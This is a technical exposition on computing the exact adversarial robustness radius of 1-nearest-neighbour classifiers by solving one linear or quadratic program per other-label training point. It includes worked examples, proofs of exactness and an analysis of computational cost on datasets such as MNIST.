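# Exact adversarial robustness of nearest-neighbour classifiers by linear programming

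## Nearest-neighbour prediction and the smallest change that alters it

A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the label of a new input from the labels of the stored examples closest to it. Each example is a list of numbers, called features, such as the pixel brightnesses of an image or a patient's blood test results. The classifier keeps the whole training set rather than fitting a formula to it. The simplest version, 1-NN, measures the distance from the new input to every training point and copies the label of the closest one. A k-NN classifier predicts the most common label among the k closest points. For example, if the three closest points are one red and two blue, a 3-NN classifier predicts blue.

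Small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make a classifier switch its prediction. Neural networks are the best-known case, but Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, point out that practically every type of classifier has this weakness, including nearest-neighbour methods. One measure of a prediction's robustness is the size of the smallest change that alters it. Researchers can only estimate this size for most classifiers, but they can compute it exactly for 1-NN with Euclidean (straight-line) distance. The method solves one linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, for each training point whose label differs from the predicted one, and keeps the smallest answer.

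### Measuring a change

The test input is z, and the perturbation δ (delta) is the vector added to its features, so the altered input is z + δ. The size of δ depends on the perturbation norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any single feature, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ.

A small example shows how much the choice matters. Take two features and two training points, a red one at (0, 0) and a blue one at (0.8, 0.4), and let z be (0.2, 0). The red point is closer, so 1-NN predicts red. Comparing the two squared distances shows that an input (x, y) is at least as close to blue as to red exactly when 2x + y ≥ 1. At z that sum is only 0.4, so a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) has to make 2δ₁ + δ₂ at least 0.6. Many perturbations do this, among them these three:

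| Perturbation δ | ℓ∞ size | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| (0.3, 0) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (0.24, 0.12) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The smallest entry in each column is in a different row, and no label-changing perturbation has a smaller value in that norm. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) describes the same pattern in general terms: ℓ1 favours changes concentrated in few features, ℓ∞ favours changes spread evenly over all features, and ℓ2 falls in between.

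The robustness radius ε* is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. In symbols, with f(z) for the label that the classifier predicts,

ε* = min ‖δ‖ subject to f(z + δ) ≠ f(z).

For the example, ε* is 0.2 in ℓ∞, 0.3 in ℓ1 and about 0.27 in ℓ2. (All three perturbations in the table leave the input tied between red and blue. The usual convention counts a tie as a change of label, since an arbitrarily small further step would break it.) A large ε* means that the predicted label is stable, whether or not it is right. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress the same point about robustness guarantees in general: a model that is confidently wrong at an input may stay wrong throughout its neighbourhood.

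The distance that the classifier uses to find the nearest training point can differ from the perturbation norm, which measures the size of a change to the input. In the example, the classifier used Euclidean distance throughout, while the table measured perturbations in three different ways. The main setting for the linear-programming method is a Euclidean classifier with ℓ∞ perturbations. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 lets every feature change by up to 0.05 at the same time, which is a reasonable model of, for example, measurement error that affects all features alike.

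A radius therefore means little unless its norm is stated. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues more generally that no single decision boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. One of its examples is ABS, an image classifier from another research group, which kept 80% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks but 8% under ℓ∞ attacks.

### Bounds from above and below

In this literature, an attack is any procedure that searches for a perturbation that changes the label. The size of any such perturbation it finds is an upper bound on ε*, the size of the smallest one. An obvious attack on the example moves z straight towards the blue point until the label changes. This happens at δ = (0.225, 0.15), so ε* is at most 0.225 in the ℓ∞ norm. The table shows that a smaller perturbation also changes the label, but we could not tell this from the attack alone.

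Verification instead gives a lower bound on ε*, by proving that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the label. A crude proof for the example uses only the distances from z to red, 0.2, and to blue, about 0.72. Moving z by a Euclidean length s increases the first distance by at most s and decreases the second by at most s, so the gap of 0.52 cannot close before s reaches 0.26. If neither feature changes by more than r, the Euclidean length of the move is at most 1.41r, so r must be at least 0.184 for the label to change.

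The bounds so far place ε* between 0.184 and 0.225. A method is exact if it makes the upper and lower bounds equal. The perturbation (0.2, 0.2) brings the upper bound down to 0.2. If neither feature changes by more than r, then 2δ₁ + δ₂ is at most 3r, so r must be at least 0.2 for the sum to reach the required 0.6. The lower bound is therefore also 0.2, and ε* = 0.2. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) organises its whole treatment of 1-NN around this agreement between attack and verification, and contrasts it with neural networks, where a wide gap usually remains between the best computable upper and lower bounds.

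Much of the work on neural networks addresses a narrower question, whether the prediction holds for every perturbation up to a fixed radius r. The annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) has this form. A typical instance consists of a network, an input image, a radius and a time limit. A tool earns points by proving that the label holds or by producing a counterexample, and earns nothing if it runs out of time or returns "unknown". In the two-point example, ε* is 0.2, so the prediction holds for r = 0.15 but not for r = 0.25. Once ε* is known, the answer for any other r follows without further computation.

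Finding the radius ε* with a verifier takes repeated tests. Brau and colleagues observe that a complete verifier, one that always supplies a counterexample when the prediction does not hold, could locate the radius by bisection, testing the midpoint of an interval and keeping the half that must contain ε*. Ten tests shrink an interval of length 1 to about 0.001. This bounds ε* closely but does not give its exact value, and it requires a verifier that always finishes. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses bisection to estimate the smallest label-changing perturbation for kernel machines, which score an input by its similarity to training points. The paper presents the results as approximate and identifies the non-convex boundary of these models as the obstacle to a certificate.

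### What a linear program is

A linear program is the problem of finding the smallest (or largest) value of a linear expression, called the objective, subject to a list of linear inequalities, called constraints. The unknown numbers are its variables. The points that satisfy every constraint form the feasible region. Each constraint keeps only the points on one side of a flat boundary, so the region is a convex shape with flat faces, though it may extend to infinity in some directions. The objective changes at a constant rate in any given direction, so if the region has corners and a best point exists, at least one corner is a best point.

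The ℓ∞ radius in the example is the answer to this linear program:

minimise t
subject to 2δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 0.6, −t ≤ δ₁ ≤ t, −t ≤ δ₂ ≤ t.

The three variables are δ₁, δ₂ and t. The last two pairs of inequalities keep t at least as large as |δ₁| and |δ₂|. Minimising t makes it equal to the larger of the two, which is the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation. The minimum is at the corner δ₁ = δ₂ = t = 0.2, where three of the constraints hold with equality.

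A solver is a program that takes such a problem and reports whether it found an optimum, no point satisfies the constraints, or the objective can improve without limit. If it finds an optimum, it also returns the best value and the variables that achieve it. In a robustness problem, the variables give a perturbation that works as an attack, and the optimality of the value rules out any smaller one. The standard algorithm is the simplex method, which in effect moves from corner to corner of the region defined by the constraints. Other algorithms are guaranteed to run in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. When the norm is ℓ2, the constraints stay the same but the objective becomes quadratic. This gives a quadratic program (QP), which can also be solved in polynomial time.

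With more training points, there is one such program for each training point whose label differs from the prediction (an other-label point), and each program has more constraints of the first type.

### Why an exact answer is unusual

The same problem is NP-hard for two popular families of classifier. No polynomial-time algorithm for it is known, and finding one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in the class NP.

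Neural networks built from ReLU units are one of these families. A ReLU unit passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired gaps in their proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. The difficulty comes from the number of ways the units can be on or off. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear and a linear program can check the property, but n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested their method had 300 units each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 91 digits.

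Tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, add up the outputs of many decision trees. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even finding an input to which an ensemble gives a positive score is NP-complete, whatever the distance measure. They did this by translating 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into an ensemble with one tree for each clause. The number of ways to pick one leaf from each tree grows exponentially with the number of trees. A hundred trees with eight leaves each allow 8¹⁰⁰, or 2³⁰⁰, combinations.

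A 1-NN classifier avoids this explosion. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compares classifiers by the number of convex, flat-sided regions into which they divide the input space, with a constant prediction in each. For 1-NN under Euclidean distance, each of the n training points has one region, its Voronoi cell, with at most n − 1 flat boundaries. The problem within a single region is no easier in kind than for a tree ensemble, but there are few enough regions to go through them all in polynomial time.

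These hardness results concern the worst case, so particular models may still be tractable. Kantchelian and colleagues still computed optimal perturbations for tree ensembles with an integer-programming solver, in running times they found acceptable. *Reluplex* proved several properties of the collision-avoidance networks because many of the on-off choices did not matter. Even so, exact verification of neural networks has been hard in practice as well as in theory. Voráček and Hein say that the smallest perturbation can be computed exactly only for very small networks. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), verifiers either compute approximate bounds or need more computation to give complete answers. Ladner and colleagues, after seven editions of the competition, still call neural network verification an open problem.

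Voráček and Hein showed that the exact radius of a 1-NN classifier can be computed in polynomial time for all three perturbation norms when the classifier uses Euclidean distance, but that the problem is NP-hard for several other pairings of distance and norm.

### Origins in 2019

The method appeared in three places within a few weeks. In May, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) noted in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* that Euclidean Voronoi cells are convex, so a quadratic program can find the point of a cell closest to a given input. Their aim was to train more robust neural networks, not to measure the robustness of 1-NN. Two papers measured it the following month. Wang and colleagues focused on ℓ2 perturbations, using quadratic programs, and briefly extended the method to ℓ∞ and ℓ1 using linear programs. Yang and colleagues, whose paper was formally published in 2020, started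 from a general attack on classifiers with convex regions and used linear programs for the 1-NN case with ℓ∞ perturbations. They credit Khoury and Hadfield-Menell with introducing the optimal 1-NN attack concurrently.

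## How the search becomes a set of linear programs

A 1-NN prediction changes when a perturbation moves the input closer to some training point with another label than to any training point with the predicted label. A linear program can include each of these comparisons between Euclidean distances as a linear inequality, because the squares of the unknown perturbation cancel when both distances are squared.

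### From two distances to one linear inequality

Let xⱼ be an other-label point and xᵢ any other training point. The perturbed input z + δ is at least as close to xⱼ as to xᵢ when

‖z + δ − xⱼ‖ ≤ ‖z + δ − xᵢ‖,

where ‖·‖ stands for Euclidean length. Neither side can be negative, so squaring both sides leaves the comparison unchanged and removes the square roots. Multiplying out the squares gives

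‖z − xⱼ‖² + 2(z − xⱼ)·δ + ‖δ‖² ≤ ‖z − xᵢ‖² + 2(z − xᵢ)·δ + ‖δ‖².

The dot between two vectors means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. The term ‖δ‖² is the only one that is quadratic in the unknown δ, and it appears on both sides, so it cancels. Collecting the remaining terms gives the constraint on which the whole method rests:

2(xⱼ − xᵢ)·δ ≥ ‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖².

The right-hand side still contains squares, but only of known quantities, so it is a number. The left-hand side is a weighted sum of the entries of δ, with known weights. For the red and blue points of the previous section, the constraint is 1.6δ₁ + 0.8δ₂ ≥ 0.48. Dividing by 0.8 gives the inequality used there, 2δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 0.6.

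The right-hand side is how much farther z is from xⱼ than from xᵢ, in squared distance. The perturbation has to make up this difference, and only its component in the direction from xᵢ to xⱼ helps.

Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, reach the same inequality geometrically. Their subject is explanation: the closest input with a different label tells a user what would have had to be different for the prediction to change. They start from the bisector, the set of points equally far from xᵢ and xⱼ. Under Euclidean distance it is a flat hyperplane at right angles to the line joining the two points, and it passes through their midpoint. If x stands for the perturbed input z + δ, the condition becomes

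(xⱼ − xᵢ)·x ≥ ½(xⱼ − xᵢ)·(xⱼ + xᵢ).

In this version, the constraints depend only on the training data, not on the test input z. A new test input changes only the point from which the perturbation is measured.

*Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (2026) applies the same cancellation to k-means clustering, which assigns each item to the group with the nearest centre. The goal is to find a change to an item's features that would move it into a chosen group, and the linear inequalities describe that group's region.

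### The Voronoi cell as a list of inequalities

Each constraint restricts the input to a half-space on one side of a bisector. The training point xⱼ is nearest to an input when the input satisfies all n − 1 constraints, one for each other training point. The inputs that satisfy them form the Voronoi cell of xⱼ. This cell is convex because it is the intersection of n − 1 half-spaces, each of which is convex.

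The inequalities use ≥ rather than >, so each cell includes its boundary. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* defines the cells the same way. Two neighbouring cells therefore share the face between them, where every point is equally close to both training points. This matters for ties, discussed below.

Finding the point of a cell closest to z is harder than finding the closest point on a single bisector, because the cell's closest point may lie inside a flat face or on an edge or corner where several bisectors meet. Wang and colleagues point out that there can be exponentially many such intersections. They also considered computing the whole Voronoi diagram first, which takes time proportional to n log n + n^⌈d/2⌉ for n points with d features (⌈d/2⌉ is half of d, rounded up). For 1,000 points with 20 features, the second term is 10³⁰.

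A linear program avoids this work because it needs only the n − 1 inequalities. The solver finds the relevant corner of the cell without listing the others.

### Programs for the three norms

For the ℓ∞ norm, the program for the other-label point xⱼ is:

minimise t
subject to 2(xⱼ − xᵢ)·δ ≥ ‖z − xⱼ‖² − ‖z − xᵢ‖² for every i ≠ j,
−t ≤ δₖ ≤ t for every feature k = 1, …, d.

The linear program's d + 1 variables are t and the d entries of δ. It has n − 1 distance constraints and 2d limits on the individual features.

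The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes, so each feature needs its own limit tₖ:

minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_d
subject to the same distance constraints,
−tₖ ≤ δₖ ≤ tₖ for every feature k = 1, …, d.

This program has 2d variables and the same number of constraints as before. Minimising the sum lowers each tₖ to |δₖ|, so the optimal value is the ℓ1 size of the perturbation. Yang and colleagues give both programs in this form, but with the perturbed input as the variable instead of δ.

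The ℓ2 norm needs no extra variables. Wang and colleagues minimise ½(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) under the same distance constraints, which makes the problem a quadratic program. The ℓ2 radius is the square root of twice the optimal value.

Each of these programs has a solution. The perturbation δ = xⱼ − z moves the input onto xⱼ, where the distance to xⱼ is zero and no other training point can be closer. The size of xⱼ − z is therefore an upper bound on the answer.

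### Keeping the features in range

The smallest perturbation may produce an impossible input, such as an image with negative brightness. Box constraints rule this out. If all features range from 0 to 1, the program gets the additional inequalities

0 ≤ zₖ + δₖ ≤ 1 for every feature k = 1, …, d.

They are linear and add no variables. They can raise the radius but never lower it, because they only remove candidates.

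For example, 1-NN labels the input z = (0.1, 0.1) red when the training points are a red one at (0, 0.3) and a blue one at (0.8, 0.1). The distance constraint is 1.6δ₁ − 0.4δ₂ ≥ 0.44. Without box constraints, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation is (0.22, −0.22), which lowers the second feature to −0.12. With box constraints, the second feature can't go below 0, so it can fall by only 0.1 and the first has to rise by 0.25. This increases the radius from 0.22 to 0.25, or by about 14%.

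Voráček and Hein include the box constraints in their programs and criticise earlier work, including that of Wang and colleagues, for leaving them out. Without these constraints, which keep inputs within their valid range, the prediction looks less robust than it is, though any guarantee still holds.

Each program can include other linear restrictions in the same way. If a feature cannot change, such as a patient's age, the constraint δₖ = 0 fixes it. With such constraints, the program for a point xⱼ may have no solution. No permitted perturbation then moves the input into the cell of xⱼ, so the search can skip that point. If none of the programs has a solution, no permitted perturbation changes the label.

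### The algorithm and why it is exact

The complete method has four steps:

1. Find the training point nearest to z and read off the predicted label.
2. For each other-label point xⱼ, set up the program for the chosen norm, with box constraints if the features have a valid range.
3. Solve each program, and record its optimal value rⱼ and the perturbation that achieves it.
4. Return the smallest rⱼ as ε*, together with its perturbation.

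We can prove that the smallest rⱼ equals ε* by showing that it is neither smaller nor larger than ε*. As before, a tie between the predicted label and another label counts as a change in the prediction.

The smallest rⱼ cannot be below ε*. The solution of the program for xⱼ moves the input into the Voronoi cell of xⱼ, where no training point is closer than xⱼ. This changes the label, so the perturbation has size at least ε*.

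The smallest rⱼ also cannot be above ε*. A smallest label-changing perturbation moves the input to a place where some training point xⱼ with a different label is at least as close as every other training point. The perturbation therefore satisfies all the constraints of the program for xⱼ, so the optimal value of that program is at most ε*.

Voráček and Hein express the same argument in terms of sets. The inputs with a changed label form a union of regions, one for each point with another label, and the distance from z to this union is the distance to the closest region. Their proof does not depend on how the classifier measures distance, but Euclidean distance gives every region flat sides, so a solver can find the closest point of each region efficiently.

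They also set the radius to zero for any input the classifier already gets wrong, since no attack is needed. The algorithm above uses the predicted label instead of the true one, so it returns a radius for every input. Both conventions give the same radius for correctly classified inputs.

### A worked example

Two training points have label A: a₁ = (0.2, 0.2) and a₂ = (0.2, 0.8). Two have label B: b₁ = (0.8, 0.5) and b₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The input is z = (0.2, 0.3), and both features range from 0 to 1.

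| Training point | Squared distance from z | Distance from z |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.01 | 0.100 |
| a₂ | 0.25 | 0.500 |
| b₁ | 0.40 | 0.632 |
| b₂ | 0.41 | 0.640 |

The nearest point is a₁, so 1-NN predicts A. There are two other-label points, b₁ and b₂, and so two programs. Each compares its point with the three other training points:

| Program | Compared with | Distance constraint |
|---|---|---|
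| b₁ | a₁ | 1.2δ₁ + 0.6δ₂ ≥ 0.39 |
| b₁ | a₂ | 1.2δ₁ − 0.6δ₂ ≥ 0.15 |
| b₁ | b₂ | 0.4δ₁ − 0.6δ₂ ≥ −0.01 |
| b₂ | a₁ | 0.8δ₁ + 1.2δ₂ ≥ 0.40 |
| b₂ | a₂ | 0.8δ₁ ≥ 0.16 |
| b₂ | b₁ | −0.4δ₁ + 0.6δ₂ ≥ 0.01 |

For example, the first row comes from b₁ − a₁ = (0.6, 0.3). Doubling this gives the weights 1.2 and 0.6, and the right-hand side is 0.40 − 0.01 = 0.39.

These programs are small enough to solve by hand for the ℓ∞ norm. In the program for b₁, adding the constraints against a₁ and b₂ removes δ₂ and leaves 1.6δ₁ ≥ 0.38, so δ₁ must be at least 0.2375. The perturbation (0.2375, 0.175) reaches this minimum. It meets those two constraints with equality and also satisfies the constraint against a₂ (0.18, where at least 0.15 is required). The optimal value is therefore 0.2375, at the perturbed input (0.4375, 0.475).

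In the program for b₂, the constraint against a₂ requires δ₁ to be at least 0.2. The perturbation (0.2, 0.2) meets this constraint and the other two, whose left-hand sides are 0.40 against a₁ and 0.04 against b₁. The optimal value is 0.20, at the input (0.4, 0.5).

The smaller value is 0.20, so ε* = 0.20. Both solutions lie well inside the valid range, so the box constraints have no effect.

The smallest perturbation leads to b₂, although b₁ is closer to z. The constraints against a₁ have almost the same deficit, 0.39 for b₁ and 0.40 for b₂. But when both features rise by t, the left-hand side grows faster for b₂ (2t) than for b₁ (1.8t), because b₂ lies in a more diagonal direction from a₁. A search that solved only the program for the nearest other-label point would have reported 0.2375, which is almost a fifth too large.

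The same constraints give the radius in the other two norms:

| Norm | Program for b₁ | Program for b₂ | ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.2375 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ℓ1 | 0.325 | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| ℓ2 | 0.291 | 0.283 | 0.283 |

For ℓ1 the smallest perturbation is (0.325, 0), which changes only the first feature and leads to b₁. For ℓ2 it is (0.2, 0.2) again. So b₂ gives the smaller radius under Euclidean distance, even though b₁ is closer by that same distance.

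The ℓ2 case also shows why each program needs all its constraints at once. The shortest Euclidean move from z to the bisector of a₁ and b₂ has length 0.277, slightly less than the correct radius. It ends near (0.354, 0.531), where a₁ and b₂ are equally far away but a₂ is closer than either, so the label is still A.

A single linear program cannot replace the two, because the whole region with label B is not convex. The points (0.4, 0.5) and (0.475, 0.4) both lie on its edge, but their midpoint, (0.4375, 0.45), is closer to a₁ than to either B point. A list of linear inequalities that must all hold can only describe a convex region. Splitting the region into one cell for each training point gives convex pieces.

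### Fewer constraints, same minimum

The program for b₁ includes a constraint against b₂, although both points have label B. If the aim is only to change the label, it does not matter which B point ends up nearest. Wang and colleagues therefore compare xⱼ only with the training points that have the predicted label. Yang and colleagues use the whole Voronoi cell and compare xⱼ with all n − 1 other training points. This report calls the first version the reduced program and the second the full-cell program.

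In the example, the reduced program for b₁ has only the constraints against a₁ and a₂. Adding them gives 2.4δ₁ ≥ 0.54, so δ₁ must be at least 0.225. The perturbation (0.225, 0.2) achieves this bound and produces the input (0.425, 0.5). The optimal value is therefore 0.225, compared with 0.2375 for the full-cell program.

Both values are correct, but for slightly different problems. At (0.425, 0.5), the points a₁, a₂ and b₁ are all at distance 0.375, but b₂ is at distance 0.347, so the input has moved into the cell of b₂, not b₁. Its label is still B, so the perturbation is a valid attack. The reduced program for b₂ still gives 0.20 because the constraint it drops was not binding, and 0.20 is again the smaller of the two values.

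The smallest value across the reduced programs always equals the smallest value across the full-cell programs. Dropping constraints can only enlarge the region a program searches, so a reduced program never gives a larger value than the full-cell program for the same point. It also never gives a value below ε*. At its solution, xⱼ is at least as close as every training point with the predicted label, so any closer training point must have another label, and the classifier's label has changed. The smallest reduced value therefore lies between ε* and the smallest full-cell value. These two are equal by the proof above, so the smallest reduced value is also ε*.

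With 60,000 training points divided equally among ten labels, each reduced program has 6,000 distance constraints, while a full-cell program has 59,999. Voráček and Hein also use the reduced form. The advantage of the full-cell program is that its solution always lies in the cell of xⱼ, so we can also identify the training point responsible for the new label.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had already left out constraints between points of the same class when they used Voronoi cells to train neural networks. They also kept only the ten nearest points from each of the other classes. This approximation was enough for their purpose, but if the solution violates a dropped constraint against a point with the predicted label, the program can return a perturbation that does not change the label.

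Sometimes a user needs to know whether the label can change to a particular one, for example from "benign" to "malignant" in a classifier with several diagnoses. For this targeted search, Yang and colleagues solve only the programs for training points with the target label, which removes eight ninths of the programs when there are ten equally common labels. The full-cell program works without modification. With three or more labels, however, a reduced program may return an input whose nearest point has a third label, as the program for b₁ returned an input closest to b₂. In a targeted search, the reduced program therefore has to compare xⱼ with every training point that does not have the target label.

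### Ties at the optimum

If ε* is positive, the smallest perturbation ends on a boundary between two labels, because if it ended strictly inside the region with the new label, a slightly shorter one would also work. In the example, the input (0.4, 0.5) is at distance √0.13, or about 0.361, from each of a₁, a₂ and b₂, while b₁ is farther, at 0.4. Whether the input is labelled A or B depends on how the classifier breaks ties.

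The value of ε* is 0.20 whichever way ties are broken. If ties go to B, the perturbation (0.2, 0.2) changes the label, and its size is exactly ε*. If ties go to A, this perturbation fails, but others succeed at sizes as close to 0.20 as desired, such as 0.201 or 0.2001. In that case there is no smallest label-changing perturbation, and ε* is the limit that the sizes approach but never reach.

The tie rule does affect whether a perturbation of size at most r can change the label when r equals the optimal value. Barceló and colleagues use two labels, positive and negative, and give every tie to the positive one. A negative prediction can therefore be changed when the optimal value is at most r, but for a positive prediction the optimal value must be strictly less than r. They prove that using the strict inequality is enough, as long as the region with the new label has a nonempty interior.

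Moving slightly beyond the boundary gives a perturbation that changes the label under any tie rule. Barceló and colleagues find a suitable direction by solving another linear program, which also works for classifiers with several neighbours. For 1-NN, it is simpler to move from the solution of a full-cell program towards xⱼ. At xⱼ, every distance constraint holds strictly, because the distance to xⱼ is zero and the distance to every other training point is positive. The constraints are linear, so they also hold strictly at every point on the way. If xⱼ has valid features, the path also stays within the box constraints.

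In the example, moving 1% of the way from (0.4, 0.5) to b₂ gives (0.402, 0.503). The squared distances from there are 0.1274 to b₂, 0.1290 to a₂ and 0.1326 to a₁, so the label is B without a tie. The move increases the perturbation from 0.20 to 0.203. Running the classifier on the shifted input is a simple way to check the whole calculation, and it helps because rounding error can leave the solver's reported optimum slightly on the wrong side of the boundary.

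Duplicate training points with conflicting labels are an exception. If xⱼ has exactly the same features as a point with the predicted label, the two points are tied everywhere, and the constraint between them becomes 0 ≥ 0, which always holds. If they are also the nearest points to z, the program returns a radius of zero. This is correct if ties count as a change of label. But if ties go to the predicted label, xⱼ can never change the prediction, and no small step will break the tie. Barceló and colleagues therefore first check whether any input satisfies the strict form of the constraints. For 1-NN, when ties go to the predicted label, this amounts to skipping every other-label point that coincides with a predicted-label point.

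## How the cost grows with training points and features

The number of programs and the number of comparisons in each both grow with the training set, so doubling the training points roughly quadruples the total number of comparisons. Each comparison is a row of d coefficients, one for each feature.

### Counting programs and coefficients

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The ten digits are about equally common, so about 54,000 training images have a different label from the one predicted for a test image, and each of them needs its own program. A full-cell program has 59,999 distance constraints with 784 coefficients each, or about 47 million numbers. They take up 376 MB in double precision, at eight bytes each. The limits −t ≤ δₖ ≤ t add only 1,568 short rows.

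Computation is a bigger obstacle than memory, because a computer can build, solve and discard each program before starting the next. The 54,000 programs for a single test image contain about 2.5 trillion coefficients in total. Reducing each program to roughly 6,000 distance constraints cuts this to about 250 billion.

A much smaller problem is to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, using 25 features per image instead of 784 pixels. The table compares the two problems, with full-cell programs in both cases:

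| | Full MNIST | MNIST 1 versus 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Training points | 60,000 | 13,007 |
| Features | 784 | 25 |
| Programs per test image | about 54,000 | about 6,500 |
| Coefficients per program | 47 million | 325,000 |
| Memory per program | 376 MB | 2.6 MB |
| Coefficients in all programs | 2.5 trillion | 2.1 billion |

The full problem has about 1,200 times as many coefficients as the small one.

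### Why polynomial time can still be slow

Yang and colleagues prove a general bound on the running time. If a classifier divides the input space into s convex regions, each with at most m linear constraints, the exact search takes time s · poly(m, d) for all three perturbation norms. Here poly(m, d) stands for some polynomial in m and d. A 1-NN classifier has s = n and m = n − 1, so the total is polynomial in n and d. (With several neighbours, the number of regions grows much faster, as a later section explains.)

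This bound rules out exponential growth but doesn't specify the powers of n and d. *Solving Tall Dense Linear Programs in Nearly Linear Time* (van den Brand, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives a randomised algorithm that solves a linear program with n constraints and d variables in time proportional to nd + d³, apart from logarithmic factors. The nd term is the number of coefficients, so any algorithm that reads the whole program needs at least that much time. Solving about n programs therefore takes time roughly proportional to n²d + nd³.

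For full MNIST, nd is 47 million and d³ is 482 million. Multiplying their sum by 54,000 linear programs gives about 3 × 10¹³, compared with about 2 × 10⁹ for the small problem. The formula omits constant factors, so these figures are not running times, but they show that a polynomial-time algorithm can still require far too much computation.

Wang and colleagues report that a commercial solver took 20 seconds to solve a single quadratic program with n = 6,000. At that rate, solving 54,000 programs for one test image would take 12.5 days. They estimate the plain method's total computation at more than n³, and they give these figures to motivate a faster algorithm, which the next section describes.

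Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, timed the exact method by running Yang and colleagues' code for ℓ2 perturbations on the digits 3 and 5, with 1,000 training images of each and all 784 pixels. It took about 30 hours. They describe this as the total for 100 test images, but their set-up mentions 200, so each image took about 18 or 9 minutes on average.

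Full MNIST would need 54 times as many programs per image, which alone would raise the time per image to between 8 and 16 hours. Each program would also have 30 times as many rows. If the time per program grew in proportion to the number of rows, one image would take between 10 and 20 days. This rough extrapolation agrees fairly well with the 12.5 days above.

According to Yang and colleagues, a single program is quick to solve, and the number of programs dominates the running time. Sitawarin and Wagner's timings fit this, falling from 30 hours to 2 when they solved only 50 programs per image instead of about 1,000. The programs are independent, so several processors can share them, but eight processors would still need more than a day and a half for a 12.5-day job.

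### What more features do

Solving the linear programs does not get exponentially harder as features are added, though some other tasks do. Each new feature adds one column to the distance constraints and one or two variables to the program.

Computing the whole Voronoi diagram, by contrast, has a worst-case running time that includes an n^⌈d/2⌉ term. Chang (2026), in *Computing the Delaunay Graph in High Dimensions*, notes that the average running time tends to grow linearly in n but still exponentially in d, and puts the practical limit at about eight dimensions. Chang timed CGAL, a geometry library, on finding which Voronoi cells share a face. For 200 random points, it took 0.6 seconds in 4 dimensions, 16 seconds in 8 and 2.6 hours in 12, and it ran out of memory in 16.

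The linear programs avoid this, but they include many constraints that might be redundant. Only the neighbours of xⱼ, the training points whose cells share a face with its own, shape its cell. If every cell had few neighbours, we could find them once and drop the other constraints for every future test input.

This would work well in two dimensions, where a typical cell in a random pattern of points has six neighbours on average, a classical result restated in *Angles of Random Simplices and Face Numbers of Random Polytopes* (2019). But calculations in *Voronoi Graph* (2024) for up to seven dimensions show this average growing by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6 with each added dimension. *On the shape of the typical Poisson-Voronoi cell in high dimensions* (Irlbeck, Kabluchko and Müller, 2025) proves that the average is roughly 2ᵈ when the dimension d is high. For d = 16, 2ᵈ is 65,536, more than the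 number of points in the MNIST training set.

Their theorem is about an infinite random pattern. In a finite training set, a cell can have at most n − 1 neighbours, and Chang measured how soon random points approach this limit. For 400 points, where the limit is 399, the results were:

| Dimensions | Pairs of cells that share a face | Average neighbours per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.6% | 30 |
| 8 | 46.3% | 185 |
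| 12 | 85.5% | 341 |
| 16 | 98.0% | 391 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 399 |

With 20 features, then, almost nothing can be discarded. Finding the neighbours is also slow. Chang's program avoids computing the full diagram by testing each pair of points separately, but it still took 18.5 hours for 1,000 points in 20 dimensions.

Chang's points were uniformly random, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation, and real data may be more favourable. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell say that in practice very few training points contribute to a cell. One possible reason is that real data often vary in far fewer directions than they have features. If all training points lay in a flat 5-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, every bisector would be at right angles to that subspace, and the cells would have the same neighbours as in 5 dimensions. Images only approximately have this structure, so their cells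 probably have more neighbours than this, but fewer than the cells of random points.

Only a few constraints determine the point of the cell closest to z, even when nearly all of them help shape the cell. The ℓ∞ program has d + 1 variables, and its optimum is normally a corner where exactly d + 1 constraints bind (hold with equality). In the worked example, d + 1 is 3, and the three constraints that bind at the solution of the full-cell program for b₁ are those against a₁ and b₂ and the limit δ₁ ≤ t.

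More constraints can bind if an extra one happens to pass through the same corner, which is then called degenerate. The program for b₂ has a degenerate corner at (0.2, 0.2), where the constraints against a₁ and a₂ and the limits on both features all bind.

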